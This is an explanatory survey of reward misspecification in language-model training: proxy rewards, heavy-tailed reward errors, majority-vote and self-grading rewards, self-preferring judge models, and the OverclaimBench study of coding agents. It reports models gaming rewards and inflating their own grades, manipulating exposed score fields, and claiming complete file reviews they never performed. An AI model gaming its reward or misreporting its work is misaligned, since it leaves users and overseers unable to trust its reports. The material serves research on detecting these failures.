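A proxy can also fail because it rewards too much, for example by treating a step towards the goal as if it were the goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how small this error can be. Their example has three states:

- **The common state** has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to move on succeeds with probability ε at each step.
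- **The intermediate state** has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move to the goal.
- **The goal** has a large reward M. The agent then returns to the common state.

Let M be 100 and ε be 1/98. On average, an agent that always tries to move spends 98 of every 100 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 99 over those 100 steps, or 0.99 per step. In general, it earns ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step, and no policy does better.

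Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 5 instead of −1. An agent that always moves then averages a learned reward of (5 + 100)/100 = 1.05 per step, while one that stays in the intermediate state gets 5. Maximising the learned reward therefore means staying there forever, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

This learned reward would pass most standard checks. Its correlation with the true reward is 0.998 over the steps of the agent that always moves. The correlation bound described earlier does reveal the risk. With that agent as the reference policy, the bound guarantees an improvement only up to a chi-squared divergence of about 44. Staying in the intermediate state has a divergence of 99, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

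Marklund and colleagues define the error more generally as a blend of reward and *value*, the amount of reward that lies ahead from a given state. They prove that any fixed share of value in the blend, however small, produces the worst possible policy if M is large enough and ε small enough. With the numbers above, a share of about 2% is sufficient.

Such blends can arise because people choose with the future in mind. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. Standard reward learning assumes that people compare only the rewards within the clips they see. Suppose they also consider what is likely to happen after each clip ends. The paper proves that the reward learned from unlimited comparisons between single steps from the same state can then equal the value plus a constant, with no separate record of what people want for its own sake.

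The paper's hypothetical case is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients in exposure therapy first resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then for longer. If the learned reward is high for each one-minute success, the AI therapist can keep collecting it by never moving the patient on to longer periods. A cured patient would leave and bring no further reward. In a 2018 experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on a learned reward similarly stayed at the top of a ladder instead of going on to get a key.

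The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the authors say their definition of a blend is probably too restrictive for real systems. The mechanism also requires a state the agent can occupy often and a goal it can't. An assistant that gives a single answer has no intermediate state to stay in. Rewarding progress is also harmless if the agent loses the points when it leaves the intermediate state, as with potential-based shaping. A developer would probably notice a therapist that never got past an intermediate step, and could fix that fault, but the agent might then settle on another.

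### Rare, enormous errors

Developers usually rely on a KL penalty to limit such problems. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that the penalty can fail if the learned reward's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, for example as 1/t³.

The construction uses a high threshold t and raises the chance of a score above t to c/t, where c is any constant. All other answers become slightly less likely. Since the favoured answers score more than t, the average score rises by roughly c or more. The table uses c = 10 and a reference policy whose scores exceed t with probability 1/t³. The average score rises by about 15 in every row.

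| Threshold t | Chance under the reference policy | Chance under the new policy | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 10 million |
| 10 million | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in a million | 0.00003 | 1 billion |

The new policy almost always behaves like the reference policy, so if the true reward runs from 0 to 1, its average can change by at most about 0.01 in the first row and a millionth in the last. The KL divergence shrinks towards zero, so even a very strict KL limit would allow the 15-point rise. With an exponential tail, exp(−t), the same construction would have a KL divergence of about 10 at every threshold, and the penalty would work.

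The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the divergence would more likely grow with the score. Training also samples from the current policy, which would almost never produce a one-in-a-billion answer. A learned reward with an upper limit prevents the problem.

Another remedy is to use a different divergence. In the table, the chi-squared divergence grows as the KL divergence shrinks. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting the Rényi divergence, a family that includes ln(1 + chi-squared), caps the rise in proxy score for a broad class of heavy tails. This cap doesn't guarantee any gain in true reward.

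Heavy tails also affect best-of-N sampling. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case where the true reward has an upper limit and errors are independent of it. With normally distributed errors, the selected answer's true reward approaches the best possible value as N grows. With exponential tails the improvement levels off, and with heavy tails the true reward falls back to the reference policy's average.

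Independence matters as much as the shape of the tail. If the scores of wrong answers vary more than those of right ones, the highest scores eventually belong to wrong answers, even when both sets of scores follow normal distributions. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates where the wrong answers catch up:

N ≈ exp(gap between the averages² / (2 × difference between the standard deviations²))

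Suppose the scores of right answers have a standard deviation of 1 and average 1 point higher than those of wrong answers. The formula gives an N of about 7 if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, and about 3,000 if it is 1.25.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one, Starling, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, but its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for strings with extreme scores, but the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they had to create heavy tails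 artificially for some of their experiments.

These findings make the heavy-tailed failure look unlikely for current reward models on ordinary text, but the models may still be unsafe to optimise. Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall under optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this happened because the errors depended on the true reward.

Gui and colleagues checked the top of the score range more directly, using 13 learned reward models on five tests with known answers. In six of the 65 combinations of model and test, all on the same code-writing test, the top-scoring eighth of answers was right less often than average. With a Starling model of the same size as the one above, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered accuracy by 16.5 percentage points. Developers may not need a new metric, because ordinary ranking accuracy predicted which combinations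 were at risk about as well as a direct measure of the top of the range did.

The other 59 results are reassuring only for small N, because each question had just 32 answers. A fault confined to the top 0.1% of answers has little effect until N approaches 1,000.

### Which assumption each result removes

The correlation bound compares a policy only with the reference policy, and only within a limited divergence. Four other results relax these conditions in different ways. The unhackability theorem compares any two policies. The theorem on omitted attributes doesn't limit how far optimisation goes. In the three-state example, the new policy need not visit each state about as often as the reference policy does, so a small error in a rarely visited state can come to dominate. The heavy-tail theorem keeps the new policy close to the reference policy in KL divergence, but drops the chi-squared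 limit on how much more likely a rare, badly overrated answer can become.

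## Rewards computed from the model's own answers

A learned reward starts from judgements made outside the policy. Some training methods do without them and compute the reward from the policy's own outputs, so nobody has to label anything. There are three common versions:

- **Majority vote:** the training program samples many answers to a question, finds the most common final answer, and gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches it and 0 to the rest.
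- **Self-certainty:** an answer earns more reward if the model was more confident while writing it. The usual measure is how far the model's probabilities for each next token were from being equal, as a KL divergence averaged over the answer.
- **Self-grading:** the model writes a grade for its own answer, and the grade is the reward.

The case for majority voting is that right answers agree while wrong ones tend to differ, so the most common answer is right more often than a single answer. Voting also takes no more compute than training on true labels, because standard algorithms already sample several answers to each question.

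### One update on a wrong majority

Suppose the health service trains its assistant this way on dose calculations. For one child's weight, the assistant gives a particular wrong dose 50% of the time, the right dose 30% of the time and other answers 20% of the time. The wrong dose wins the vote, so it earns the reward.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where such an update leads. Fully optimising any reward with a KL penalty multiplies the reference policy's odds of one answer over another by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between the two answers' rewards and β is the weight of the penalty. Here the gap is 1 and the reference is the current policy, so with β at 1, each full update multiplies the majority answer's odds by about 2.7.

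| Answer | Reward from the vote | Before | After one full update | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 1 | 50% | 73% | 95% |
| Right dose | 0 | 30% | 16% | 3% |
| Other answers | 0 | 20% | 11% | 2% |

A real training step covers only part of this distance, but in the same direction, so the next vote is more lopsided. The probability of the right dose falls exactly as fast as that of the nonsense answers, because the reward doesn't distinguish between them. He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer never changes, its probability converges to 100%.

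When the policy prefers a wrong answer, sampling more answers makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate sampling luck from the policy's underlying preference and show that extra samples reduce only the luck. If there are two possible answers and the policy gives the right one 40% of the time, the vote is wrong about 73% of the time with 9 samples and about 98% of the time with 101.

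A wrong label doesn't always mean many wrong rewards, though. In a sample of ten dose calculations with the proportions above, the five wrong doses wrongly get a 1 and the three right ones wrongly get a 0, so eight of the ten rewards are wrong. But if 16 answers scatter so widely that the winner has two votes and the right answer has one, only three rewards are wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, cites a run in which only 37% of the majority labels were right at the start of training but 92% of the rewards were.

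### Gains, then collapse

Test-time reinforcement learning, a method from 2025, applies majority-vote training to the test questions themselves, without their answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) recounts that the method raised the majority-vote accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, from 66.4% to 85.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model's average accuracy on single answers also ended up above 66.4%, which could not have happened if training had only pulled those answers towards the original majority votes.

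In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on three collections of mathematics problems and tested it on separate competitions. At its peak, training with majority-vote rewards roughly doubled the starting accuracy for all three collections. For two of them, it matched the best result from training on true labels, within the margin of error. For the third and hardest, accuracy reached 75% of the final result from true labels, then declined after 400 to 600 steps.

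The decline coincided with a sudden jump in the reward. The collapsed model wrote what looked like random tokens, followed by nearly the same final answer regardless of the question. These outputs earned the maximum reward because identical answers always agree.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collapse in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model. The training reward, which had a maximum of 2 for agreement plus a readable answer, rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, the model answered "1" to almost every problem, which was correct for about 2.4% of them. When the team extended training to ten passes through the data, majority voting again led to almost complete agreement and near-zero accuracy.

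The KL divergence from the starting policy stayed low in the extended run because only the few tokens of the final answer had to change, which adds little to a penalty summed over all the tokens. In one example, the model correctly calculated that a sum was −5/3 and then gave the answer as 1.

Ye and colleagues therefore stopped the reward from acting on the answer tokens, so it could change only the reasoning before them. With this change and a refined vote, training stayed stable for all ten passes. For each of three models, the average score on nine benchmarks came within 0.7 points of the score from training on true labels. But blocking the shortcut doesn't correct a consensus the model reaches by faulty reasoning.

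He and colleagues tried five rewards based on agreement or confidence and tuned the training settings for each. Nearly every run eventually got worse, and even runs with the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. How a run failed depended on the reward. One reward multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. At 0.9 per token, an answer of 10 tokens scored 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scored 0.00003, so the model learned to give short answers. Rewards that averaged confidence over the tokens led the model to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

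Results also vary a good deal between models. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, by Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), only models specialised in mathematics gained from majority voting, and self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Earlier work by He and colleagues found self-certainty to be one of the slower rewards to fail, so how well it seems to work may depend on how long researchers train the model.

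### Why wrong labels can cancel

Wilson and colleagues argue that the effect of majority voting should be judged across a whole batch of questions. Following a single question, as in the dosing example, suggests that voting can only entrench what the model already prefers. But a training step works out, for each question in the batch, how to change the model's parameters to make the rewarded answers more likely, then adds up these changes and applies the total to parameters that all the questions share. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In one batch of 256, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, yet the combined update raised the expected true reward on 82% of them.

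The effect on training therefore depends on how the errors add up. Wilson and colleagues compare the majority-vote update with the one that true labels would have produced from the same answers, and divide the difference into two parts. *Shrinkage* is the fraction of the true-label update that majority voting fails to deliver, which shortens the step without changing its direction. *Misdirection* is the part at right angles to the true-label update, as a fraction of that update's length. After 20 steps of one run, shrinkage was 0.02 and misdirection was 0.24, so the majority-vote update went 98% as far in the true-label direction and pointed 14 degrees away from it.

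Suppose 100 wrong labels each push the parameters sideways by one unit. If the pushes have unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and the total is about √100 = 10 units. If they all have the same direction, the total is 100. The paper's formula for a batch of B questions is:

misdirection² = ε × k² × (1 + (εB − 1) × a) / (1 + (B − 1) × b)

Here ε is the share of questions with wrong labels, and k is the typical size of an error relative to the typical contribution from a true label. The *coherence* of the errors, a, is how closely pairs of them align, from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for identical ones. The coherence of the true-label contributions is b. The table uses ε = 30%, k = 1 and b = 0.022, the value the team measured on questions with correct majorities.

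| Questions in the batch | Misdirection, unrelated errors (a = 0) | Misdirection, shared direction (a = 0.022) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 2,560 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 25,600 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

A larger batch removes the misdirection when the label errors are unrelated, however often the labels are wrong, but when the errors share a direction, the misdirection levels off at 0.30. In the model the team trained, majority-vote errors had a coherence between 0.0002 and 0.0004 at the start of training, about the same as for a random reward.

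### Random flips and shared rules

The most direct test of this account keeps the number of errors fixed and changes only their pattern. Wilson and colleagues took the true rewards for a set of answers and flipped some of them, either at random or by a rule that targeted the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones. They estimated the cosine between the update from the flipped rewards and the update from the true rewards, correcting for chance differences between batches. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Because these are estimates, they can be slightly above 1.

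| Rewards flipped | Cosine, random flips | Cosine, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

If each reward r is 0 or 1 and flips at random with probability ε, its expected value becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)r. Training compares each answer with the average for its group, so the constant ε drops out. With 30% of rewards flipped, the expected update keeps its direction and shrinks to 40% of its original length. Flipping by length takes the reward away from long correct answers and gives it to short wrong ones on every question, and at 30% this preference for short answers outweighs the signal about correctness.

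Majority voting scored 0.997 on the same answers, indistinguishable from 1. A learned reward model scored 0.982, with a confidence interval from 0.974 to 0.991. Self-certainty scored 0.90, or 0.97 after a correction for length. The last two rewards fall short of 1 because they favour the same kind of answer on every question, such as a confident one, and increasing the batch size does not average out this bias.

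A cosine of 0.982 is an angle of about 11 degrees, less than the 14 degrees by which majority voting deviated in a single batch. Unlike that deviation, the reward model's error recurs in every batch. Whether an error this small does harm depends on how long training continues, so a measurement at one point isn't enough to tell.

Rahman and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels in complete training runs by replacing some of the true answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer to the same question. With 30% of the labels corrupted, most models did about as well as with clean labels. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science at 70%, but Llama models got worse at 50% and above. So the error rate does matter in practice, at least for models with weaker preparation.

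The same reasoning may explain the collapses, although Wilson and colleagues didn't measure any updates during one. Once "1" has won the vote on many unrelated questions, training on each of those labels makes "1" more likely on every question, because the questions share the parameters that produce the final answer. The errors then push the model in a common direction. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports a simpler case in which a small model answered 64 multiple-choice questions, each with a single letter. When rewarded for agreement, the model settled on the same letter for most of the questions.

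Two other studies fit this pattern. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), training a small model on its own majority answers raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 1.5 points. Training it on the consensus of several other models, which are less likely to share its mistakes, raised accuracy by 4.5 points, and training it on true labels raised accuracy by 5.5. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026), a model fine-tuned on its own majority readings of 250 charts lost accuracy on new types of chart in all five runs, by between 8.4 and 18.8 points. A model that misreads one chart probably misreads others in the same way, though the study didn't test that explanation.

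### Where the match with true labels ends

Wilson and colleagues' result is that the two kinds of label produce the same expected update from the same model. Full training runs can still end with different models. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each kind of label on identical questions. On MATH-500, the accuracy of single answers rose by 23.7 percentage points with majority voting and 26.2 with true labels. The accuracy of a vote among 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority voting and to 84.5% with true labels. Self-training mostly taught the model to give its majority answer more often, while true labels also improved the majority answer.

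In a separate test, doubling the batch didn't clearly narrow the gap, so misdirection within each step probably isn't the main cause. Errors from different steps were slightly aligned (average cosine 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward), and they accumulated a little faster than unrelated errors would. The labels also had to come from the current policy. Labels from the original model were nearly as accurate but delivered much less of the true-label update. The runs were short, and the team didn't analyse what happened after step 15, when the model's outputs became much more random.

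The account also predicts trouble when training repeats the same questions until their errors build up. He et al. found nearly the opposite. Runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while runs on 512 or more ended in reward hacking. Even training on 32 problems chosen because their majority answers were wrong improved results on other tests. This may be because the model soon gives the same answer every time to each problem in a small set. All its answers to a problem then earn the same reward, so none is above average and training stops changing the model before the errors can spread.

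### Grades that a model gives itself

Under majority voting, an answer earns a reward only if other samples support it. Self-grading removes even that constraint. The model earns the full reward by giving itself a grade of 1, whatever its answer, so the best policy is to always give a 1.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested this with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. When Llama-3.1-8B's own grades were the reward for summarising news articles, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the true score, measured by overlap in wording with a reference summary, stayed at about 0.05. With an external reward and no self-grading, the true score was about 0.20. Overlap in wording is itself a crude proxy for the quality of a summary.

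In another version, the model still graded itself, but an external score supplied the reward. Its grades then exceeded the true score by about 0.55 on average, compared with 0.92 when the grades were the reward. Much of the inflation therefore came from ordinary overconfidence or a harsh scoring rule, and using the grades as the reward added the rest. The inflation was only about 0.20 when the task was to classify film reviews. The other model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right.

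In 2026, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* placed models in four training environments with deliberate loopholes. Where a model's assessment of its own work affected its reward, it learned to overstate the correctness of its answers. Where the environment exposed the field that held the score, models learned to manipulate that field. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that models discovered the self-grading exploit by chance and that the reward then amplified it. Ordinary performance sometimes held steady or improved while an exploit spread, so a developer who tracked only test accuracy could have missed it. Other models picked up some of the exploits when they trained on the outputs of a model that had already learned them.

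Self-grading can work when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. He et al. trained models on a puzzle where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression with a given value, and had each model judge whether its own expression was correct. The judgements became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit them, and then recovered, while the true success rate kept rising. For a version already trained to follow instructions, the success rate rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. A dose recommendation can't be checked so quickly, and a model grading its own advice may also favour its own phrasing.

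### What a few true labels add

Agreement and confidence cannot reveal a collapse, because both are highest when the collapse is complete. Shafayat and colleagues recommend that developers keep a small validation set with true answers and stop training when accuracy on it peaks. With 200 labelled problems, an accuracy of 44% has a margin of error of about 7 points, which is precise enough to detect a fall to 2.4%. Slow declines are harder to detect. In a larger, 14-billion-parameter model, Ye and colleagues saw accuracy under majority voting rise from 76.3% to 79.8% and then fall to 75.1%, a drop that could easily go undetected with 200 problems.

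Published comparisons already rely on such labels. When a majority-vote run collapsed late, Ye and colleagues reported the point where it scored best on a labelled validation set, so the scores overstate how well a method that is supposed to need no labels performs without them. He and colleagues propose the time to collapse as a test of which models will benefit from reinforcement learning, one that needs little compute and no labels. It predicted the gains of seven models well, but it does require true answers, because they define collapse as the step at which the accuracy of the rewards drops below 1%.

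Labels can also correct the training. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which obtaining true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose problems where the vote was likely to mislead, but not when they chose at random. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tested an ideal version that used the true answers to suppress wrongly voted samples, which greatly reduced collapse. A developer without those answers has to guess which votes are wrong, because a confident majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

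## Models that grade models, and agents that report on their own work

The health service might have a separate judge model grade its assistant's answers, since a model that grades itself can award itself full marks. If the judge is a copy of the assistant's model, or a similar model from the same developer, the two can make the same mistakes. For example, if both confuse the strengths of infant and junior paracetamol syrup, the assistant could recommend the wrong dose and the judge could mark it correct.

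A judge produces its verdict as it does any other text, by assigning a probability to each possible next token. When it chooses between answers A and B, it gives some probability to the token "A". *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) uses that probability as the judge's score for A. A judge can also write a grade, such as 4 out of 5 for accuracy, or rank a list of answers. Unless the developer gives it tools or records to check, its verdict depends on the text it is given and what it learned in training.

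*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour outputs from its own model more than their quality justifies. *Family preference* is the same tendency towards outputs from related models, such as when one Qwen model judges another. Both are hard to measure because the outputs a judge favours may actually be better.

### Separating bias from quality

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that the obvious measure can be badly misleading. Four families of open models judged pairs of answers to 194 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders, for 9,312 judgements in total. Judges saw answers from other models in their own family but never their own answers. A family's *support* from a judge is the share of its comparisons that it wins, with a tie counting as half a win. The table compares two families.

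| | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|
| Support from the family's own judge | 62.0% | 49.7% |
| That judge's average support for the other three families | 46.0% | 50.1% |
| The other three judges' average support for this family | 54.4% | 42.1% |
| Bias if we compare families (first row minus second) | +16.0 points | −0.4 points |
| Bias if we compare judges (first row minus third) | +7.6 points | +7.6 points |

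Qwen and Yi show the same amount of bias when judges are compared on the same family's answers, which removes the difference in answer quality. Comparing families instead makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi impartial, because every judge's support partly reflects answer quality, and Qwen wrote the strongest answers of the four families and Yi the weakest.

The algebra is short. Write the support that judge j gives family c as:

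support = 0.5 + b(c) + g(j, c)

Here b(c) is the strength of family c's answers, averaged over all judges, and g(j, c) is the extra support they get from judge j. The strengths add up to zero over the four families, and the extras add up to zero for each judge and each family. If a family's strength is b, the other three therefore average −b/3, and comparing families gives 4/3 × (b + g). Comparing judges gives 4/3 × g, which doesn't depend on b. Across the four families, the family comparison had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the answers. The judge comparison was positive for every family, between 3.4 and 8.4 points.

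Awuni and colleagues also recorded how predictable each answer was to each judge. On average, a judge gave the tokens in its own family's answers about twice the probability it gave tokens in other answers. Including predictability in the statistical model shrank the family effect by 61%. This fits the idea that judges favour familiar text but doesn't prove it, because better answers may also be more predictable. Adding human verdicts on 248 of the comparisons didn't shrink the family effect, although the two annotators agreed only moderately.

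The order of the answers mattered more than the family. Swapping the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. If a judge ignored position and independently picked its preferred answer with probability p each time, it would contradict itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never above 50%. The Gemma judge contradicted itself 78.8% of the time, so position must have affected its choices, usually by leading it to choose whichever answer came first. The researchers counted contradictory verdicts as ties, which cancels the effect of position but also hides any family preference in those pairs.

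### Do judges favour their own answers?

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) also held the answer fixed and changed the judge, this time with current models and medical questions. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions asked by practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote which. The table shows four of the eight judges, with places from 1 (first) to 8 (last) derived from the published win rates and rank differences.

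| Judge | Average place it gave its own answers | Average place the other seven judges gave them | Share of rival answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 18.8% |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven, or 1.26 when the researchers removed the grading criteria. Claude Opus 5 gained only one place from judging itself, compared with almost three for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the last column alone would suggest that Claude Opus 5 is the most biased judge and Qwen3.8 27B the least. The other judges also ranked Claude Opus 5 near the top.

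A model can rank its own answers highly and still give them low grades. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers close to first but graded them 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, probably because it grades everything harshly.

The doctors in Ansari and colleagues' study have not finished reviewing the answers, so each model's grades are compared with other models' grades, not with medical quality. GPT-5.6 Sol might have better judgement than the other seven. But all eight judges rated their own answers higher than the other judges did, and it would be odd if they were all right. More likely, each model grades by roughly the standard it writes by. If so, its approval of its own answer gives the health service little information beyond the answer itself.

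Roytburg and colleagues tested whether a judge favors its own wrong answers more than it favors other models' wrong answers. They took questions that the judge had got wrong and another model had got right, and recorded the probability that the judge voted for its own answer. Then they replaced that answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question and measured the probability again. Only the difference between the two probabilities counts as self-preference, since the rest is ordinary error on hard questions.

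On a general knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62% and other models' wrong answers about 43%, a self-preference of 19 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two figures were 35.5% and 35.2%. Across all the experiments, the correction removed an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. That average understates the problem for some models because it includes reductions of more than 100%, where the judge preferred the other model's wrong answer. The larger models often kept a clear preference for their own.

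The distinction between bias and error matters less to the health service than to the researchers. A judge that picks a wrong answer over the right one 43% of the time will approve many wrong doses, whatever their source. And if the judge is the same model as the assistant, it will tend to have trouble with the same questions the assistant gets wrong. A judge from another model family would remove the extra 19 points, but it would reduce the 43% only if it could correctly answer the questions the assistant couldn't.

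*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference when judges didn't know the source. To avoid differences in writing style, the researchers had each of ten models choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 ready-made sentences, 30 times over. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7. The selections differed recognisably between models, since a simple classifier could identify which model had made one 51% of the time, against 10% by chance.

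Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than other selections, in one case by 1.09 points. However, other judges also tended to score those selections highly. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, average self-preference was 0.003 points, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06. This estimate leaves out two judges that gave at least 81% of their scores as one of two adjacent numbers. Including them raised it to 0.18 points, but this was no longer significant once the analysis let the effect differ between judges. That analysis also found large differences between judges, so the average of about zero may combine judges that score their own selections too high with others that score them too low.

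The researchers then labelled each selection as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "your own selection" label produced scores 0.43 points higher than the other label, regardless of the selection's true source. In a repeat with research proposals, the same label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a scale from 1 to 10, but lowered the score for feasibility.

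### What would reconcile the results

These findings are compatible if self-preference is mostly a preference for familiar wording and ways of arguing. Medical answers contain many of these features, while the story selections had none. Chae and colleagues object that a judge's own selections should also have been the most familiar to it, but a tendency to choose certain story elements is probably a much weaker signal than several paragraphs of prose.

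Random error can explain part of the medical result. A judge that ranked answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average, so random error pulls weak answers up towards the middle. That could account for Qwen3.8 27B placing its own answers at 6.7 when the others placed them at 7.0. It can't explain the largest part of the result, which is that GPT-5.6 Sol placed its own answers at 1.7 when the others placed them at 4.7.

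The results on labels also seem to conflict. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the models' names on 200 questions, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. But a judge that sees the name "gpt-5.6-sol" has to recognize it as its own, whereas Chae and colleagues told the judge outright that an answer was its own. Testing both kinds of label on the same answers would show whether this difference explains the conflict.

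A more decisive experiment would have an unrelated model rewrite all the medical answers in one style, then compare the judges' rankings before and after the rewrite with doctors' rankings. If the judges' advantage shrank, style was responsible. The doctors' rankings would also show which judges were right, and a few trusted labels like these can help correct a judge's scores.

The choice of judges affects published comparisons. When Awuni and colleagues used a panel in which one judge came from the same model family as one of the two candidates, 18.5% of the outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel. In the medical study, the two judges with the strongest self-preference were both from OpenAI. Ansari and colleagues note that OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical AI benchmarks.

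### Reviews of files that agents never opened

An agent's final report is often all that a user or a judge reads. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these reports are true. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, appeared in September 2026 and gives coding agents five sets of files to review, each containing planted defects.

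| Task | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores full payment-card numbers and returns them to users |
| Review of a company's computing infrastructure | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm has its response switched off |
| Release check for a payments service | 221 | 4 | A function checks permission for the first account in a batch and no others |
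| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
| Planning a software team's next few weeks of work | 519 | 3 | A nightly backup reports success while failing |

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. The eight commercial models ran in their developers' own command-line tools, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. All the files for a task fitted in each commercial model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The prompts did not pressure the agents to cut corners, and asked them to describe the scope of their review.

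What an agent did can be checked without judgement, because the transcript records every command and its output. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent, or any helper agent it had started, received at least one line found only in that file. This test is lenient, since one line out of a thousand is enough, but agents still left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%).

| Run | Number of runs | Share of planted defects missed |
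|---|---|---|
| Agent opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Agent left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Agent left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Agent left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

The misleading reports, shown in the last two rows, make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs, reported that it had read all of them in full, and missed all three errors. Other reports misled without a false statement. GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had opened only 136 of them.

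Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects 58.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file, mainly because they left files unread. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose full evidence they had read and 1.8% of the others. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed defects even more often, partly because many of those runs came from the proof review, where the errors were hard to spot. But their users knew the review was incomplete and could arrange another, while users who received a false claim had no reason to.

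An agent can read a file without checking it. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form and then approved the proof. The model seems to have recognised a familiar argument and reproduced the usual version instead of examining the one it was given.

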